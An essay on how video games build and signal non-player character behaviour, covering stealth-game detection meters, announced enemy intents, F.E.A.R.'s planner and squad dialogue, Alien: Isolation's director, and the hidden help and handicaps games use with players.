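Even then, a detection value must first rise high enough before the guard recognises Fisher. GMTK explains that in games of this kind, the value may rise more slowly if the player is far away, in dim light, crouching, still, or only at the edge of the guard's vision.

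Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the value runs from 0 to 100. The guard becomes suspicious at 40 and raises the alarm at 100. The value rises by 50 a second in good light and by a quarter of that, 12.5, in shadow.

| | In light | In shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Guard becomes suspicious | 0.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Guard raises the alarm | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Time between the two | 1.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |

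A guard catches a player who takes three seconds to cross a lit doorway. If the doorway is in shadow, the same walk brings the guard's detection value to 37.5, and he doesn't turn his head.

The stage in between warns the player, as a sword's wind-up does. If the guard says something when the value reaches 40, a player standing in the light has 1.2 seconds to get out of sight. Without that line, the player would learn of the guard's suspicion only when the alarm went off. An unexplained delay can also look like a fault, which is why Bungie removed a similar pause from *Halo*.

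Games mark the stages in various ways. In *The Sensory Systems of Guards in the Game*, Thompson mentions a meter that fills up in *Far Cry*. The guards in *Splinter Cell* walk over to inspect a disturbance, which Thompson describes as pretending that they didn't really see the player. That description seems slightly unfair, because a half-filled detection value is a reasonable counterpart to being unsure, and an unsure person would go and take a closer look.

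*Blacklist*'s barks range from a vague "I saw something" to a line about a light going out in a particular place. The specific line is more useful because the player learns which action gave him away.

A character's posture also helps show what it has noticed. *AI, CPU Cycles, and Twitter*, a post on Shamus Young's blog, asks readers to imagine a guard who hears a noise and walks towards it as he normally would, with his head up and his arms at his sides. Even if the code has put him on high alert, players can't see that, and he looks even dumber than if he had ignored the noise. Much of the work of building such a system is therefore in the animation.

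### Fairness, consistency, feedback and intelligence

Walsh writes in *Modeling Perception and Awareness in Tom Clancy's Splinter Cell Blacklist* that a model of a guard's senses needs fairness, consistency, good feedback and intelligence.

Fairness depends on what players expect, even when that is unrealistic. GMTK quotes Walsh as saying that what matters is "what the player thinks the NPC should be able to see or hear". A guard in *Blacklist* hears only half as well when he is off screen, because players feel cheated when someone they can't see hears them. Bungie made *Halo*'s signals louder until more players understood the code, whereas Walsh's team changed the code to match what players already assumed. Players who don't know about the rule will overestimate how well an off-screen guard can hear, but this only makes them more careful than necessary.

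Players also expect walls to muffle sound, and *Blacklist* imitates this by measuring the distance from a noise to a guard along a path through doorways and other openings. A noise made ten metres away on the other side of a wall might have to travel fifty metres to reach the guard.

Consistency means the same action should get the same response, so players can plan around it. If a noise draws a guard once, players should be able to use a noise to lure another guard later.

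Walsh (2014) argues in *Modeling AI Perception and Awareness in Splinter Cell* that realistic senses are not enough without feedback, because players need to understand both the perception model and the guard's current state. Thompson says that most games leave out smell because it is hard to convey who can smell what. Blendo Games' *Skin Deep* (2025), a developer's account of a comic game about sneaking around spaceships full of pirates, describes one way to convey it. After the player has been down a rubbish chute, the game drops a smell at the player's position every second and usually marks it with a floating question mark. Each smell lasts eight seconds. Pirates walk to the smells they notice, so they end up following the player's trail. The code treats a smell as a kind of sound that can pass through closed doors.

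The pirates are meant to be "lovably dim", but Blendo Games found that making them dim in an understandable way took a lot of work. The pirates originally switched their attention too fast for players to follow, so the studio made them wait a second before turning to something new, even though the program could easily handle every event as it happened. If several explosions go off in one place, the pirates notice only the first.

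Walsh sets a modest standard for intelligence. He says an opponent can avoid being dumb without being smart, as long as it is plausible at all times. In *Blacklist*, a guard may investigate if a lamp that was on five seconds ago is now off, but he won't panic over a light that someone switched off five minutes ago. If he finds a dead colleague, he never goes back to strolling along his route.

Walsh warns that fairness, consistency and intelligence often conflict. Giving characters weaker hearing when they are off screen is fair to the player, but the same footstep can then have different results depending on where the camera points. A guard who investigates every thrown stone is consistent, but he will look foolish after the first few.

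### Putting the guard's senses on the screen

*Mark of the Ninja* (2012) goes further and shows players what the guards can see and hear. In *Reinventing stealth in 2D with Mark of the Ninja* (Alexander, 2012), lead designer Nels Anderson calls most stealth systems "pretty invisible". Players are told to be careful, but they can learn how far a sound carries or how close they can get only by taking risks and failing. In Anderson's game, a blue ring shows exactly how far any noise that an enemy could hear reaches. The guards' vision cones are visible, the ninja's appearance shows whether he is in light or shadow, and players can check how far a noise will carry before they make it.

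This is possible partly because the game shows a flat world from the side. The same information is harder to fit into a three-dimensional view. *Metal Gear Solid* (1998) put the guards' vision cones on a small radar map, but the radar jammed during a full alert, as CritPoints' *Stealth Game Spotting Deconstruction* (2015) explains. *Splinter Cell: Conviction*, the predecessor to *Blacklist*, drained the colour from the whole screen when the player was hidden. The effect was obvious, but in PC Gamer's *Splinter Cell* interview the developers say they found it jarring and that it hid a good-looking game for much of the time. For *Blacklist* they went back to a light on Fisher's back.

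*Shadow Tactics*, viewed from above, displays the detection value on the ground. When a guard notices someone, yellow spreads through his vision cone, and he spots the intruder when it reaches them. The distance between the yellow and the intruder shows players how much time they have left. The game's developers wrote in *Game Developer* that they wanted to keep what was fun about older games of this type while fixing their lack of feedback.

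Showing everything changes how a game feels. *Thief*'s programmer Tom Leonard, whom GMTK quotes, wanted to get players' hearts pounding by keeping them on the edge of discovery, which works only if they aren't sure how safe they are. A horror game such as *Alien: Isolation* would be much less frightening if players could see exactly where the monster was looking. Jamie Cheng, a producer of *Mark of the Ninja*, found that he was less interested in guessing whether a guard would hear him than in building an elaborate death trap. How much a designer should reveal depends on whether players are meant to feel more like hunters, as in *Mark of the Ninja*, or more like burglars, as in *Thief*.

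### Enemies that announce their moves

Some turn-based games show the player what an enemy will do next. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, the player fights monsters by choosing each turn between cards that attack and cards that block damage. A symbol above each monster, called its intent, shows whether the monster is about to attack, defend or do something else, and how much damage an attack will do.

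The early prototypes had no such symbols. Casey Yano, one of the game's two developers, told Wiltshire (2018) in *Why revealing all is the secret of Slay The Spire's success* that players had to guess whether to attack or defend. This wouldn't matter in many role-playing games, where a player who loses a fight can reload, but in *Slay the Spire* one bad fight can ruin the whole attempt, and random attacks felt like punishment.

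The developers first tried a line of text at the top of the screen describing the enemy's next move. This worked badly with more than one enemy, since players had to click on each monster to read its plan, and they kept playing cards on the wrong one. Symbols that were always visible fixed this, but they couldn't describe unusual conditions as text could, such as a special effect if the player dealt exactly seven damage.

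The developers also worried that exact numbers would turn the game into arithmetic, so they tried using icons to show ranges. A small sword meant up to 5 damage, a scimitar meant 10 to 15, and a scythe meant 25 or more. This made players think harder. Suppose each blocking card stops 5 damage and the monster is about to do 11. A player who sees only a scimitar knows that two cards will let through between 0 and 5 damage and has to decide whether a third is worth playing, whereas the exact number would show that only 1 gets through. Some players also wondered whether the damage was random.

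When the developers gave exact numbers to testers who had played for hundreds of hours, their results didn't change, because they had already memorised nearly all the values. Hiding the numbers had mainly tested memory. Other players stopped blocking just in case and began investing in cards that pay off slowly. None of the testers wanted to go back. This is the developers' recollection, without figures, but the explanation makes sense, because a player who knows that no attack is coming can safely do something else.

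Anthony Giovannetti, the other developer, says in Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Slay The Spire saved digital card games from stagnation* that intents gave the player "perfect information". That is true only of the enemy's next move, because players still don't know which cards they will draw.

*Into the Breach*, a game about defending cities from giant insects, is built around the same idea. The insects move into position and show what they are going to attack. The player then moves three large fighting machines before the attacks land. Justin Ma, one of the game's two designers, explains in PC Gamer's *Everything you need to know about Into the Breach* (2017) that in many strategy games the player loses if the AI does something smart and wins if it does something dumb. The designers wanted a game that would be fun however well the AI played.

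An insect scores each possible attack by adding five points for every building or player's machine it would hit and subtracting two for every fellow insect. It usually picks from the options with the best scores, and it doesn't reconsider once it has announced an attack. The player can then push it aside so that it hits another insect instead, and much of the game consists of arranging this. The scoring does discourage insects from hitting each other, but a player who relied on that would wrongly predict what the insect does after the push. The announcement is a better guide than any theory about what the insect wants, but it is reliable only because the insect can't change its mind.

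The designers of *Into the Breach* gave up a lot to make every attack clear. Ma told Wiltshire, in *Into the Breach's interface was a nightmare to make*, that they would give up a cool idea for clarity every time, and that the interface took half of the game's four years of development. An early version let enemies target anything within three squares, but with several enemies on the board, nobody could tell which one was aiming at what. The designers cut attacks down to three types, which hit a neighbouring square, fly straight until they hit something, or drop onto a square further along a line. They dropped weapons with star-shaped and triangular effects, though Ma thought those were fun. They also replaced an early boulder launcher, which Davis enjoyed but which was hard to describe, with an artillery version. When testers read three sentences about a weapon and still didn't understand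 it, the designers replaced the description with a small animation.

They also gave up some surprise. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Into The Breach* preview calls the enemy "entirely predictable", and Matthew Davis, the other designer, admits that a strategy game without randomness starts to feel like a puzzle. Players can still be surprised at the start of each turn, when they see what the enemies have chosen to do, and by the varied combinations of machines, enemies and maps. Once they have seen the enemies' choices, players who lose a city can usually work out which of their own moves was the mistake.

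In *Slay the Spire*, players could choose to take an item called the Runic Dome, which gave them an extra point of energy for playing cards each turn but hid all the enemies' intents. According to Untapped.gg's *How to Read Enemy Intent in Slay the Spire 2*, the sequel has kept the intents but has not brought back the Dome.

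## How do games fake awareness and teamwork?

An insect in *Into the Breach* attacks where the game shows it will, because the program has already made the choice. Designers can also fake awareness by signalling that a character knows, perceives or coordinates something when nothing in its code does so. Some of the apparent cleverness of the soldiers in the shooter *F.E.A.R.* (2005) is faked this way, and Orkin, who built their planner, has explained which parts are real.

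### How one soldier decides

A soldier in *F.E.A.R.* has a list of goals, such as KillEnemy, Cover and Dodge. Only one is active at a time, and whenever something important changes, the program checks again which goal matters most. Each goal describes a state of the world that the soldier should bring about. For KillEnemy, that state is the target being dead.

The planner reaches a goal by chaining actions together. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the soldier can do it, and effects, which are true afterwards. Attack requires a loaded gun and results in a dead target. Reload results in a loaded gun. If the gun is empty, the planner starts from the goal of a dead target, finds that Attack would achieve it, and puts Reload before Attack. Nobody had to write a rule telling soldiers to reload before they shoot. Orkin based the scheme on STRIPS, a 1970 planning program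 from Stanford.

Often more than one plan would work, so every action has a cost and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total. In *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games*, Orkin describes soldiers who can shoot from the open, which takes one action, or go to cover and shoot from there, which takes two. If every action cost 1, they would always shoot from the open. Orkin wanted them to look intelligent by preferring cover, so he raised the cost of the plain attack to 5. The plan that uses cover still costs 2, so the planner chooses it whenever the soldier knows of cover he can use. This difference in cost makes the soldier look to players as if he values his life.

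We can predict little about a character's behaviour from its goals until we know what actions it can take. Orkin describes giving a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier walks his rounds and shoots the player on sight. The assassin clings to a wall, then jumps down and attacks with his fists. The rat has no way of attacking, so the planner never finds a plan for killing the player, and the rat keeps patrolling. Someone watching the rat could not guess that it also has the goal of killing the player.

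The planner also produced some behaviour by accident. The developers were surprised to see soldiers who were well clear of a grenade turn their heads to watch it land. The actions for running away and flinching weren't available at that distance, so the planner used the action for looking at a disturbance, which was meant for soldiers who hear a noise. The head turn was an accurate sign of awareness, since the soldiers had detected the grenade.

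### The blocked door

Orkin's best example of what planning adds is a soldier who sees the player in an office. The program records the player in the soldier's memory, KillEnemy becomes the soldier's most relevant goal, and the planner returns a two-step plan to go to the player and hit him. Before the soldier arrives, the player slams the door and blocks it with his body. The soldier no longer has a route, so the plan fails, and getting through the doorway becomes his most relevant goal. He then carries out a new one-step plan, kicking the door.

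The door stays shut, so the program marks it as impassable in the soldier's memory and drops the goal of getting through the doorway. The program then returns to the KillEnemy goal and makes the same plan as before, but this time its route-finding code avoids the door. The soldier runs round to the side of the office, dives through the window and attacks.

A player would probably say that the soldier tried the door, realised it was no use and thought of the window. That is fairly close to what happened. "Realised" corresponds to the stored fact about the door, which stops the route-finder from leading him back to it. "Thought of the window" slightly overstates what he did, because the window was already on his map as a possible way through. Still, a player who thinks the soldier has learned about the door will correctly expect him to come in another way.

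### Flanking without a plan to flank

The soldiers' teamwork comes from a separate and much simpler piece of code. Every so often, a coordinator sorts the soldiers into squads according to who is standing near whom. Each squad can carry out one squad behaviour at a time, or none. There are only four:

- Get-to-Cover sends soldiers without good cover to a safe position while one squad member keeps firing.
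- Advance-Cover moves them to cover closer to the player, again with one firing.
- Orderly-Advance moves them in single file, each covering the man in front and the last one facing backwards.
- Search splits them into pairs that go through the rooms of an area.

To start a squad behaviour, the code looks for soldiers who can fill the roles and sends them orders. Each order becomes another goal that competes with the soldier's existing ones. If a grenade lands beside him, running away usually takes priority over the order, and the squad behaviour fails.

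When the player's shots make a soldier's position unsafe, Get-to-Cover picks another from a list that the soldier's sensors keep up to date, checks that nobody else is going there, and orders him to move while another soldier fires. If a wall is in the way, his route may take him behind it and out at the player's side. The soldier is only heading for the only safe position on his list, but the player sees one enemy pinning him down while another flanks him.

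In Advance-Cover, each soldier moves up to the next cover. If walls and furniture send some soldiers left and others right, they seem to be making a coordinated pincer attack. Orkin says that retreats come about in a similar way and that the game has no complex squad behaviours.

The intention to flank came from the level designers, whose job was to build spaces with furniture to hide behind, windows to dive through and several entrances for flanking. A player who expects the soldiers to flank will therefore often look in the right direction, but he would be wrong to expect a soldier to pass up good cover straight ahead for a better angle.

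In a designer diary on GameSpot, the studio promised players that their opponents would "flank you", and Orkin's 2005 paper lists flanking among the things squads do. Both descriptions match what players see on the screen, but Orkin didn't explain until 2006 that the game had no code for flanking.

### Dialogue that follows the decision

Players might have seen all this movement as confusion if the soldiers had kept quiet. In *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, Orkin gives the team's philosophy as "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen." He notes that developers remember the game for its planner, but reviews and forum discussions show that players remembered the squads.

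The team preferred conversations to single barks. When a soldier is hit, another asks how he is, and he answers that he is hit or that he is all right. When the squad has lost the player, one soldier asks another whether he can see anything, and the other says no or calls out a position. These exchanges suggest that the soldiers are working together, which separate shouts don't.

The program chooses these lines only after the squad code has determined what everyone will do, so the talking has no effect on what happens. Soldiers usually follow orders, but the orders come from the squad code and never from the soldier who shouts. The player who wrote on a forum that the soldiers not only gave each other orders but "actually DO what they're told" was therefore half right.

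Some lines of dialogue describe things the program can't do. The last survivor of a squad calls out something like "I need reinforcements", but the developers never built a way for him to summon any. The player keeps walking, soon meets more soldiers, and assumes they are the reinforcements. Those soldiers were already part of the level, so the trick takes almost no extra work.

Dialogue can also explain why a character is doing nothing. A soldier who stays put while the player shoots at him looks stupid, so he shouts "I've got nowhere to go!" The line protects the soldier's reputation, as Orkin says, but it is also accurate, because the soldier's position is bad and he doesn't know of a better one. Without it, a player couldn't tell whether the soldier had no options or his code had stopped working.

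Because the dialogue was separate from the planner, programmers had to attach lines by hand throughout the code and use a lot of trial and error to get them right. For example, after an explosion tore off a soldier's limbs, his colleague might ask him "What's your status?" Orkin later proposed treating each line as an action with preconditions and effects. The planner would then have a soldier shout about a grenade in order to make his friend move, which would turn much of the pretence into real communication.

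### Purposes that players supply

Many players told the *F.E.A.R.* team that its soldiers reminded them of the marines in *Half-Life*, a shooter from 1998. Orkin found this a little depressing because it suggested little progress in seven years. In a post that Kotaku reprinted in a collection of developers' secrets, the developer Tom Forsyth wrote that only two enemies in *Half-Life* would attack at once, while any others ran to random places and shouted lies such as "flanking". A single social-media post is weak evidence, but if it is right, players saw little difference between soldiers moving under orders and soldiers running around at random.

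*Halo*'s designers relied even more on players to infer intent. *They're Random, Baby!* describes players as "naively confident in your AI programmer". If enemies are standing near the power switch for a tractor beam, players assume the enemies know to protect it. The designers wanted players to keep believing that the enemy had a strategic objective, and admit that they "mostly faked this". As a result, enemies felt like opponents working against the player rather than obstacles that happened to be in the way.

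The same notes describe how the make-up of a group can suggest a purpose. The designers expected players to conclude that the aliens weren't prepared for them if they met only Grunts, and that the aliens were interested in the place if they met Elites. In fact, the person who put the Elites there had decided that the place was important.

In *Far Cry*, two mercenaries complain about the heat and the insects, which makes them seem to have a life outside the fight. Pinchbeck points out that their recorded conversation contains nothing that helps the player, who can finish the game without hearing it. Once the two men notice the player, they go back to fighting like all the others. The recording never has to agree with anything they do later, so it is a very safe way to fake that life.

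### A past invented on demand

*Halo*'s designers expected players to believe that enemies had objectives until they saw them just standing around. Players can lose belief in the pedestrians of a large game city in the same way. Simulating thousands of people with homes and errands takes too much computing power, so many games create pedestrians near the player and have them turn at random at each junction. This looks fine until the player follows one and notices that it has no destination.

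*Perceptually Realistic Behavior through Alibi Generation* (Sunshine-Hill and Badler, 2010) proposes giving a simulated pedestrian a purpose only when the player might notice that he lacks one. At first the program stores little more than his position and walking direction. If the player follows him for a while, or blocks the pavement so that he has to find another route, the program invents a destination, called an alibi. To the player, he seems to have been heading there all along.

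The alibi has to fit everything the player has already seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of every 100 people who set off along a certain street, 60 are going home, 30 to a restaurant and 10 to an office. The player has watched this man walk past the turning for the restaurant. Since people in this simulation always take the shortest route, he can't be one of the 30. Of the other 70, 60 are going home, so the program should give him a 60/70, or about 86%, chance of going home and about a 14% chance of going to the office.

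The program must then choose an answer at random according to those probabilities. If it always picked the most likely one, everyone the player followed down that street would be going home, and a patient player would notice. Sunshine-Hill and Badler say that when the program does this properly, what the player sees is statistically indistinguishable from a simulation of the whole city. Once the program has chosen, the man has a real destination, and the player can predict his route from it.

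### Hints for the alien

*Alien: Isolation* (2014) had a harder problem, because its players spend hours studying a single character. They are trapped on a space station with the monster from the 1979 film *Alien*, and they can distract it or scare it off but never kill it. *The Perfect Organism*, Thompson's article in Game Developer, draws on a talk by the game's lead AI programmer, Andy Bray, to explain that two programs control the monster. One moves the alien's body based on what its simulated senses detect, such as the sound of footsteps. The other, called the director, always has the player's location and occasionally gives the alien a hint about where to look.

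The director keeps a number called the menace gauge. It rises when the alien is a short walk from the player, when the player can see it, or when it shows up close on his motion tracker and could reach him quickly. It rises much less when the alien is close by but has no quick route to him. When the gauge has been high for too long, the director sends the alien to another area or up into the air vents. Švelch's *Should the Monster Play Fair?* reports that when the gauge has stayed low for a set time, the director gives the alien a new hint. A player in a locker who hears the alien leave may think it has lost interest in him, when the director has actually sent it away to give him a rest.

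Bray says the alien doesn't cheat, because it has to find the player for itself once it reaches the area. But in 42 forum posts that Švelch analysed, written before and after Bray's 2016 talk, players complained that the alien was "psychic" or that their character carried a homing beacon. Some thought it teleported, which it does only twice, when the game moves it into position for a film sequence. Others said that an invisible tether kept it near the player, and people who modified the game later found settings that did much the same. About a week after release, one player worked out that something must be sending the alien over from time to time, but the idea didn't catch on.

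I think the alien does cheat, because it gets hints from a program with complete information that its own senses didn't supply. Players who felt that it knew more than it should were noticing a real feature of the code. Švelch found that some players accepted this because they wanted the experience of the film and didn't think a monster should be fair. Those who objected wanted the alien to be a separate creature, like an animal, that relied only on its own senses. He chose the posts for their relevance, so we can't use them to estimate how many players held either view.

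The alien also appears to learn. If a player keeps hiding in lockers, it may start looking inside them. All of its behaviours are in the game from the beginning, but some stay locked until the player triggers them. The developers made sure that nothing connected with the player's death could unlock a behaviour, since he might never find out what he was doing wrong. Some behaviours unlock at fixed points in the story if the player hasn't already triggered them. None of the posts in Švelch's study criticised this pretend learning. Players seem to have minded the alien secretly having information much more than its being simpler than it looked.

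### What is behind each signal

The state that a player reads into a signal may exist in the program, exist only in a smaller or cruder form that the game exaggerates, or not exist at all.

| What the player sees or hears | What the program contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A *F.E.A.R.* soldier shouts "I've got nowhere to go!" | He knows of no better position | True signal |
| A *F.E.A.R.* soldier gives up on a blocked door | A record that the door is impassable | True signal |
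| A *Halo* Grunt runs away screaming | A rule for fleeing when a leader dies | True state, exaggerated |
| *F.E.A.R.* soldiers flank the player | Orders to move to cover | True state, exaggerated |
| The alien learns to search lockers | A ready-made behaviour, unlocked by the player's actions | True state, exaggerated |
| A *F.E.A.R.* soldier calls for reinforcements | He is the last of his squad, but no call goes out | No state behind the call |
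| A *Half-Life* enemy shouts "flanking" | A random destination | No state |
| *Halo* enemies guard a power switch | Mostly nothing about the switch | No state |
| *Far Cry* mercenaries chat about insects | A sound recording | No state |

A few cases move between rows. If the story unlocks the alien's locker search and the player has never hidden in a locker, the alien's apparent learning isn't a response to anything the player did. The city pedestrian gets a real destination only once the player follows him.

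A true signal can also come with a fake action. In the shooter *Spec Ops: The Line*, enemies shout that they are about to throw a grenade, step out of cover and swing an arm, but they never throw anything. PC Gamer's *Enemies in Spec Ops* explains that the grenade appears in mid-air on its way to the player. If the player shoots the enemy first, the game drops a grenade at his feet to maintain the illusion. The shout is still an accurate warning that a grenade is coming, which is all the player needs to know.

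A faked signal can also lead players to expect something that does happen. When an enemy says "I need reinforcements", the line doesn't summon anyone, but players expect more enemies, and more arrive. By contrast, a player who believed the "flanking" shout in *Half-Life* would turn to guard his side, while the enemy might be running anywhere. Whether a faked signal misleads a player in practice therefore depends on what he does with it, and a designer who knows the level can often make the false belief come true.

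### Secret help and secret handicaps

Games also hide things that are in the code, usually to help the player. Game Developer's *Tricks of the trade* reports that Ken Levine, the creator of the shooter *BioShock*, said its enemies deliberately miss their first shot so as not to punish players who haven't noticed them. The game's AI designer later corrected this, explaining that enemies start a fight with very poor aim and improve as it goes on, so the first shot almost certainly misses. PC Gamer adds that a single bullet can reduce a player's health to 1% but can't kill them. This makes players think they barely survived.

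In *The Last of Us*, the player sneaks past enemies with a companion. Palumbo's *The Last of Us Part II Companion and Enemy AI* quotes Anthony Newman, a co-director of the sequel, as saying that in the first game the companion would "just never be seen" during these scenes. The game fakes the guards' unawareness, making them ignore a companion in front of them so that the player isn't punished for the computer's mistakes.

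These tricks are easy to defend when the only opponent is a program, but *Gears of War* used one in matches between people. Its developers had found that around 90% of newcomers would never play online again if they didn't get a kill in their first couple of matches, so the game secretly made newcomers' shots do more damage until they had a few kills. When this became public years later, some players were angry because the help had put other players at a disadvantage.

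Strategy games more often have to help the computer, since it can't keep up with a good player under equal rules. Soren Johnson, who worked on the *Civilization* series, discusses which kinds of help players will accept in Game Developer's *Our Cheatin' Hearts* (2009). At higher difficulty levels, computer-controlled civilisations pay less for units, buildings and technology. Players have never much minded, because the effect on any one turn is too small to notice, and those who look into it usually see why it's needed. But the first *Civilization* also let the computer create free units in parts of the map that the player couldn't see, and sometimes gave it a free Wonder, one of the great buildings that civilisations race to complete. Players could accept losing that race to a rival with a steady discount, but they felt cheated when a Wonder that appeared from nowhere wasted many turns of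 their work.

Players could also feel cheated when the computer wasn't cheating. In *Civilization III*, computer players treated human and computer rivals alike in diplomacy. They sold technology to poor neighbours for whatever those neighbours could afford, a sensible tactic that good human players also used. As a result, the computer civilisations all stayed at about the same level, and players became convinced that they had formed a cartel against the human. As with the pincer attack in *F.E.A.R.*, players saw a conspiracy when each character was following a simple rule. This made *F.E.A.R.* better, but in *Civilization III* it caused so much resentment that the designers of the next game deliberately restricted trade between computer players.

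Johnson's remedy is openness, which he calls "the antidote to suspicion and distrust". His best evidence comes from racing games, many of which secretly speed up the computer's cars when they fall behind and slow them down when they get ahead. Players often notice, and then their wins feel unearned and their defeats look rigged. *Mario Kart* also helps whoever is losing, but it does so by giving the drivers at the back the best items when they collect them on the track. Everyone can see this rule and benefit from it, so few people object. Švelch similarly suggests that *Left 4 Dead*, a zombie game, may have avoided the arguments about *Alien: Isolation* because its makers told players that a director was controlling the attacks. He also points out that this gave up the mystery that the alien's designers wanted to keep.

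Being open with players takes more than an announcement, though. *Puzzle Quest* is another game of matching coloured pieces whose players suspected the computer of cheating when it got lucky. New pieces fall in from above the screen, and about 2% of the time, three of the same colour land together and give a free match. If each match the computer makes has that chance of producing a free one, the computer has about a 64% chance of getting at least one free match in fifty. The developers repeatedly promised that the game was fair, but many players didn't believe them because they couldn't see where the pieces came from.

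Surprisingly, Johnson thinks the *Puzzle Quest* team should have secretly cheated in the player's favour, by making sure that only the human ever got lucky drops, and then openly given the computer better equipment and spells to restore the balance. That would probably stop the complaints, since people rarely investigate their own good luck, but it treats openness as a way to prevent suspicion rather than something players are owed.

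## What makes players stop believing in a character?

Players who accuse a computer opponent of cheating still treat it as an opponent that wants to win. Other failures make them see only a program that has gone wrong. *Halo*'s designers thought most players were looking for an excuse to see it that way. In *They're Random, Baby!*, they complain that players "will see flaws even where there aren't any". They also call players naively confident in the AI programmer, which sounds like the opposite. Both remarks could be true if players give the AI the benefit of the doubt only about what they can't see. They will assume that a group of enemies near a power switch has orders to guard it, but that an enemy standing still in front of them is broken.

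### Features that look like faults

In early versions of *Halo*, enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognising them as an enemy. The designers wanted to give players a chance to attack first, or to retreat from a fight that was too hard. But playtesters took the pause for a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character. A real soldier might well hesitate on meeting a stranger, but players couldn't see that the alien was still working out who they were.

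According to *Teaming Up with Halo's AI* (Wu, 2007), a short post on a *Halo* fan site, the pause later came back in the Jackal snipers, birdlike aliens with long-range rifles, and turned one of the most frustrating parts of *Halo 2* into a far more enjoyable part of *Halo 3*. This is a fan's judgment, not Bungie's, and the pause wasn't the only change. According to *Kig-Yar/Gameplay*, a page on the fan-written wiki Halopedia, the snipers in *Halo 2* shot incredibly fast and, on the hardest setting, killed the player with a single hit. In *Halo 3* they took longer to aim and wore a visor that gave off a purple light when they sighted a target. The light warned players, showed them where the sniper was, and gave the delay a visible reason, which the pause in the first game never had. Wu may be right that the snipers became more fun, but we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the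 pause.

Bungie's enemies could also look broken when players fought them from the wrong distance. They seemed oblivious to danger when shot from far away, and robotic and awkward up close. The designers adjusted weapon ranges and the distance at which enemies became active so that most fights happened where the AI looked best.

### Behaviour that contradicts itself

The mercenaries in *Far Cry* are human, so unlike the Trigens they can swim. Pinchbeck describes how a few shots or thrown rocks can lure a whole group of eight to ten into the water, where they tread water indefinitely and shout abuse at an enemy they can't see. They can't use their weapons while swimming, but they stay there until the player draws them out or shoots them.

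Pinchbeck explains this as a conflict between two behaviours. The mercenaries are in a combat state, so they track where they last saw or heard the player and shout accordingly, but they have also made themselves defenceless and do nothing about it. Their shouting makes this worse because it shows that they know about the danger they are ignoring. If they swam in silence, players could suppose that they hadn't noticed anything. Players also have a clearer idea of what a man would do under fire than of what a genetically engineered ape would do, so they give the mercenaries less benefit of the doubt.

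Wardrip-Fruin quotes Orkin on a similar fault in *No One Lives Forever 2*. If the player shot a man who was working at a desk, the man completed his task, got up and tidied his chair away before he collapsed. Each of the man's goals had its own small state machine, and only the one for working recorded that he was sitting down. It had to return him to a standard position before any other goal could take over, even dying. *F.E.A.R.*'s planner avoids this because its actions can all check the same record of the situation, so a character at a desk can die in a way that suits someone sitting.

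Planners can also produce contradictory behavior. In a reply to Wardrip-Fruin's post, Richard Evans imagines a character who decides to run away from a guard because the guard is a Zorg, and Zorgs are scary. The planner passes the decision to run, but not the reason for it, to the route-finding code, which picks a path straight through a crowd of Zorgs. The player sees only the running and is unlikely to guess that the character is afraid of Zorgs.

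Wardrip-Fruin argued that the simple planning in *F.E.A.R.* works because its soldiers have little to do and don't live long. Orkin's slides for a 2006 talk put their estimated lifespan at 12.23 seconds. In *Halo*, tougher enemies may have seemed more intelligent because they lived long enough to show what they could do, though a longer life also gives a character more time to contradict itself.

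### Failing to look the player in the eye

*BlackSite* (2007) is a shooter in which the player fights alongside a squad and has to keep up its morale. Pinchbeck found that the squad members sometimes couldn't look him in the eye and seemed to stare over his left shoulder wherever he moved. He thought this greatly damaged any sense that they had minds, even though the code behind them was clearly complex.

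Pinchbeck contrasts them with Alyx Vance, the player's companion in *Half-Life 2: Episode Two*. While driving, he glanced across and saw her smiling at his character. She then looked away, as if she realised he had noticed. He calls this "such a (small) human action". Both cases are one player's reactions, but they suggest why a basic social cue can matter more than an elaborate model of morale. Players can tell in a second whether a character is looking at them, but they may need several fights to notice that its morale has changed.

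### *Eliza*, *Tale-Spin* and *SimCity*

While *BlackSite*'s squad was more complex than players could easily see, *Eliza*, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, was much simpler than its users supposed. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist by picking out keywords from what the user types and turning parts of the sentence into a question. Some users at first thought it could understand ordinary language. Computer scientists began to use "the Eliza effect" for this kind of mistake, in which people's expectations make a simple program seem complex. *Three Play Effects*, a 2007 conference abstract by Wardrip-Fruin, discusses this effect alongside two others that he named. He developed the idea in a book.

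Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 2.3*, recalls that as a teenager he soon started playing with *Eliza*, which quickly broke the illusion. If a user types that the program is going to repeat everything as a question, it asks what makes the user think it is going to repeat everything as a question. Free conversation made *Eliza* seem intelligent, but it also let people discover how simple the program was. Sherry Turkle, who interviewed and observed users, found that many avoided questions that would confuse the program. Even these users had to learn something about how it worked in order to protect the illusion.

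Designers can also protect the illusion by limiting what people can do. In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, students asked for advice about their problems and received random yes-or-no answers, which they took for a counsellor's considered opinions. Wardrip-Fruin thinks even slightly more varied random answers, like those of a Magic 8-Ball toy, would soon have revealed the trick. *F.E.A.R.* limits players in a similar way, letting them overhear the soldiers' dialogue but not ask the soldiers anything.

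*Tale-Spin*, a story-writing program that James Meehan described in 1976, has the opposite problem. In one of its stories, a hungry bear called Arthur asks a bird called George where to find honey. George believes that Arthur trusts him. The program has George imagine what would follow if Arthur believed there was honey somewhere. He draws four conclusions, then works out what would follow from each. None of these outcomes would make George happier or unhappier, so he falls back on his basic personality and decides to lie.

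None of this reasoning appears in the printed story. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 5.4*, quotes a similar story in which a man called Tom offers a bird called Wilma a worm if she will tell him where some berries are. The next sentence says only that she "was inclined to lie to Tom". As far as a reader can tell, the program might have chosen this at random, yet it reports every hall and staircase on Tom's walk. Users could only choose from menus, so they couldn't have discovered the characters' reasoning by experimenting. Wardrip-Fruin calls it the Tale-Spin effect when a complex program seems simple because its workings stay hidden. The strategy-game opponents that Wetzel and Anderson tested may be another example, since players found the complex ones no more realistic than the simple ones. Wardrip-Fruin thinks *F.E.A.R.* avoids the problem through its dialogue, which let him hear when the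 soldiers had lost track of him.

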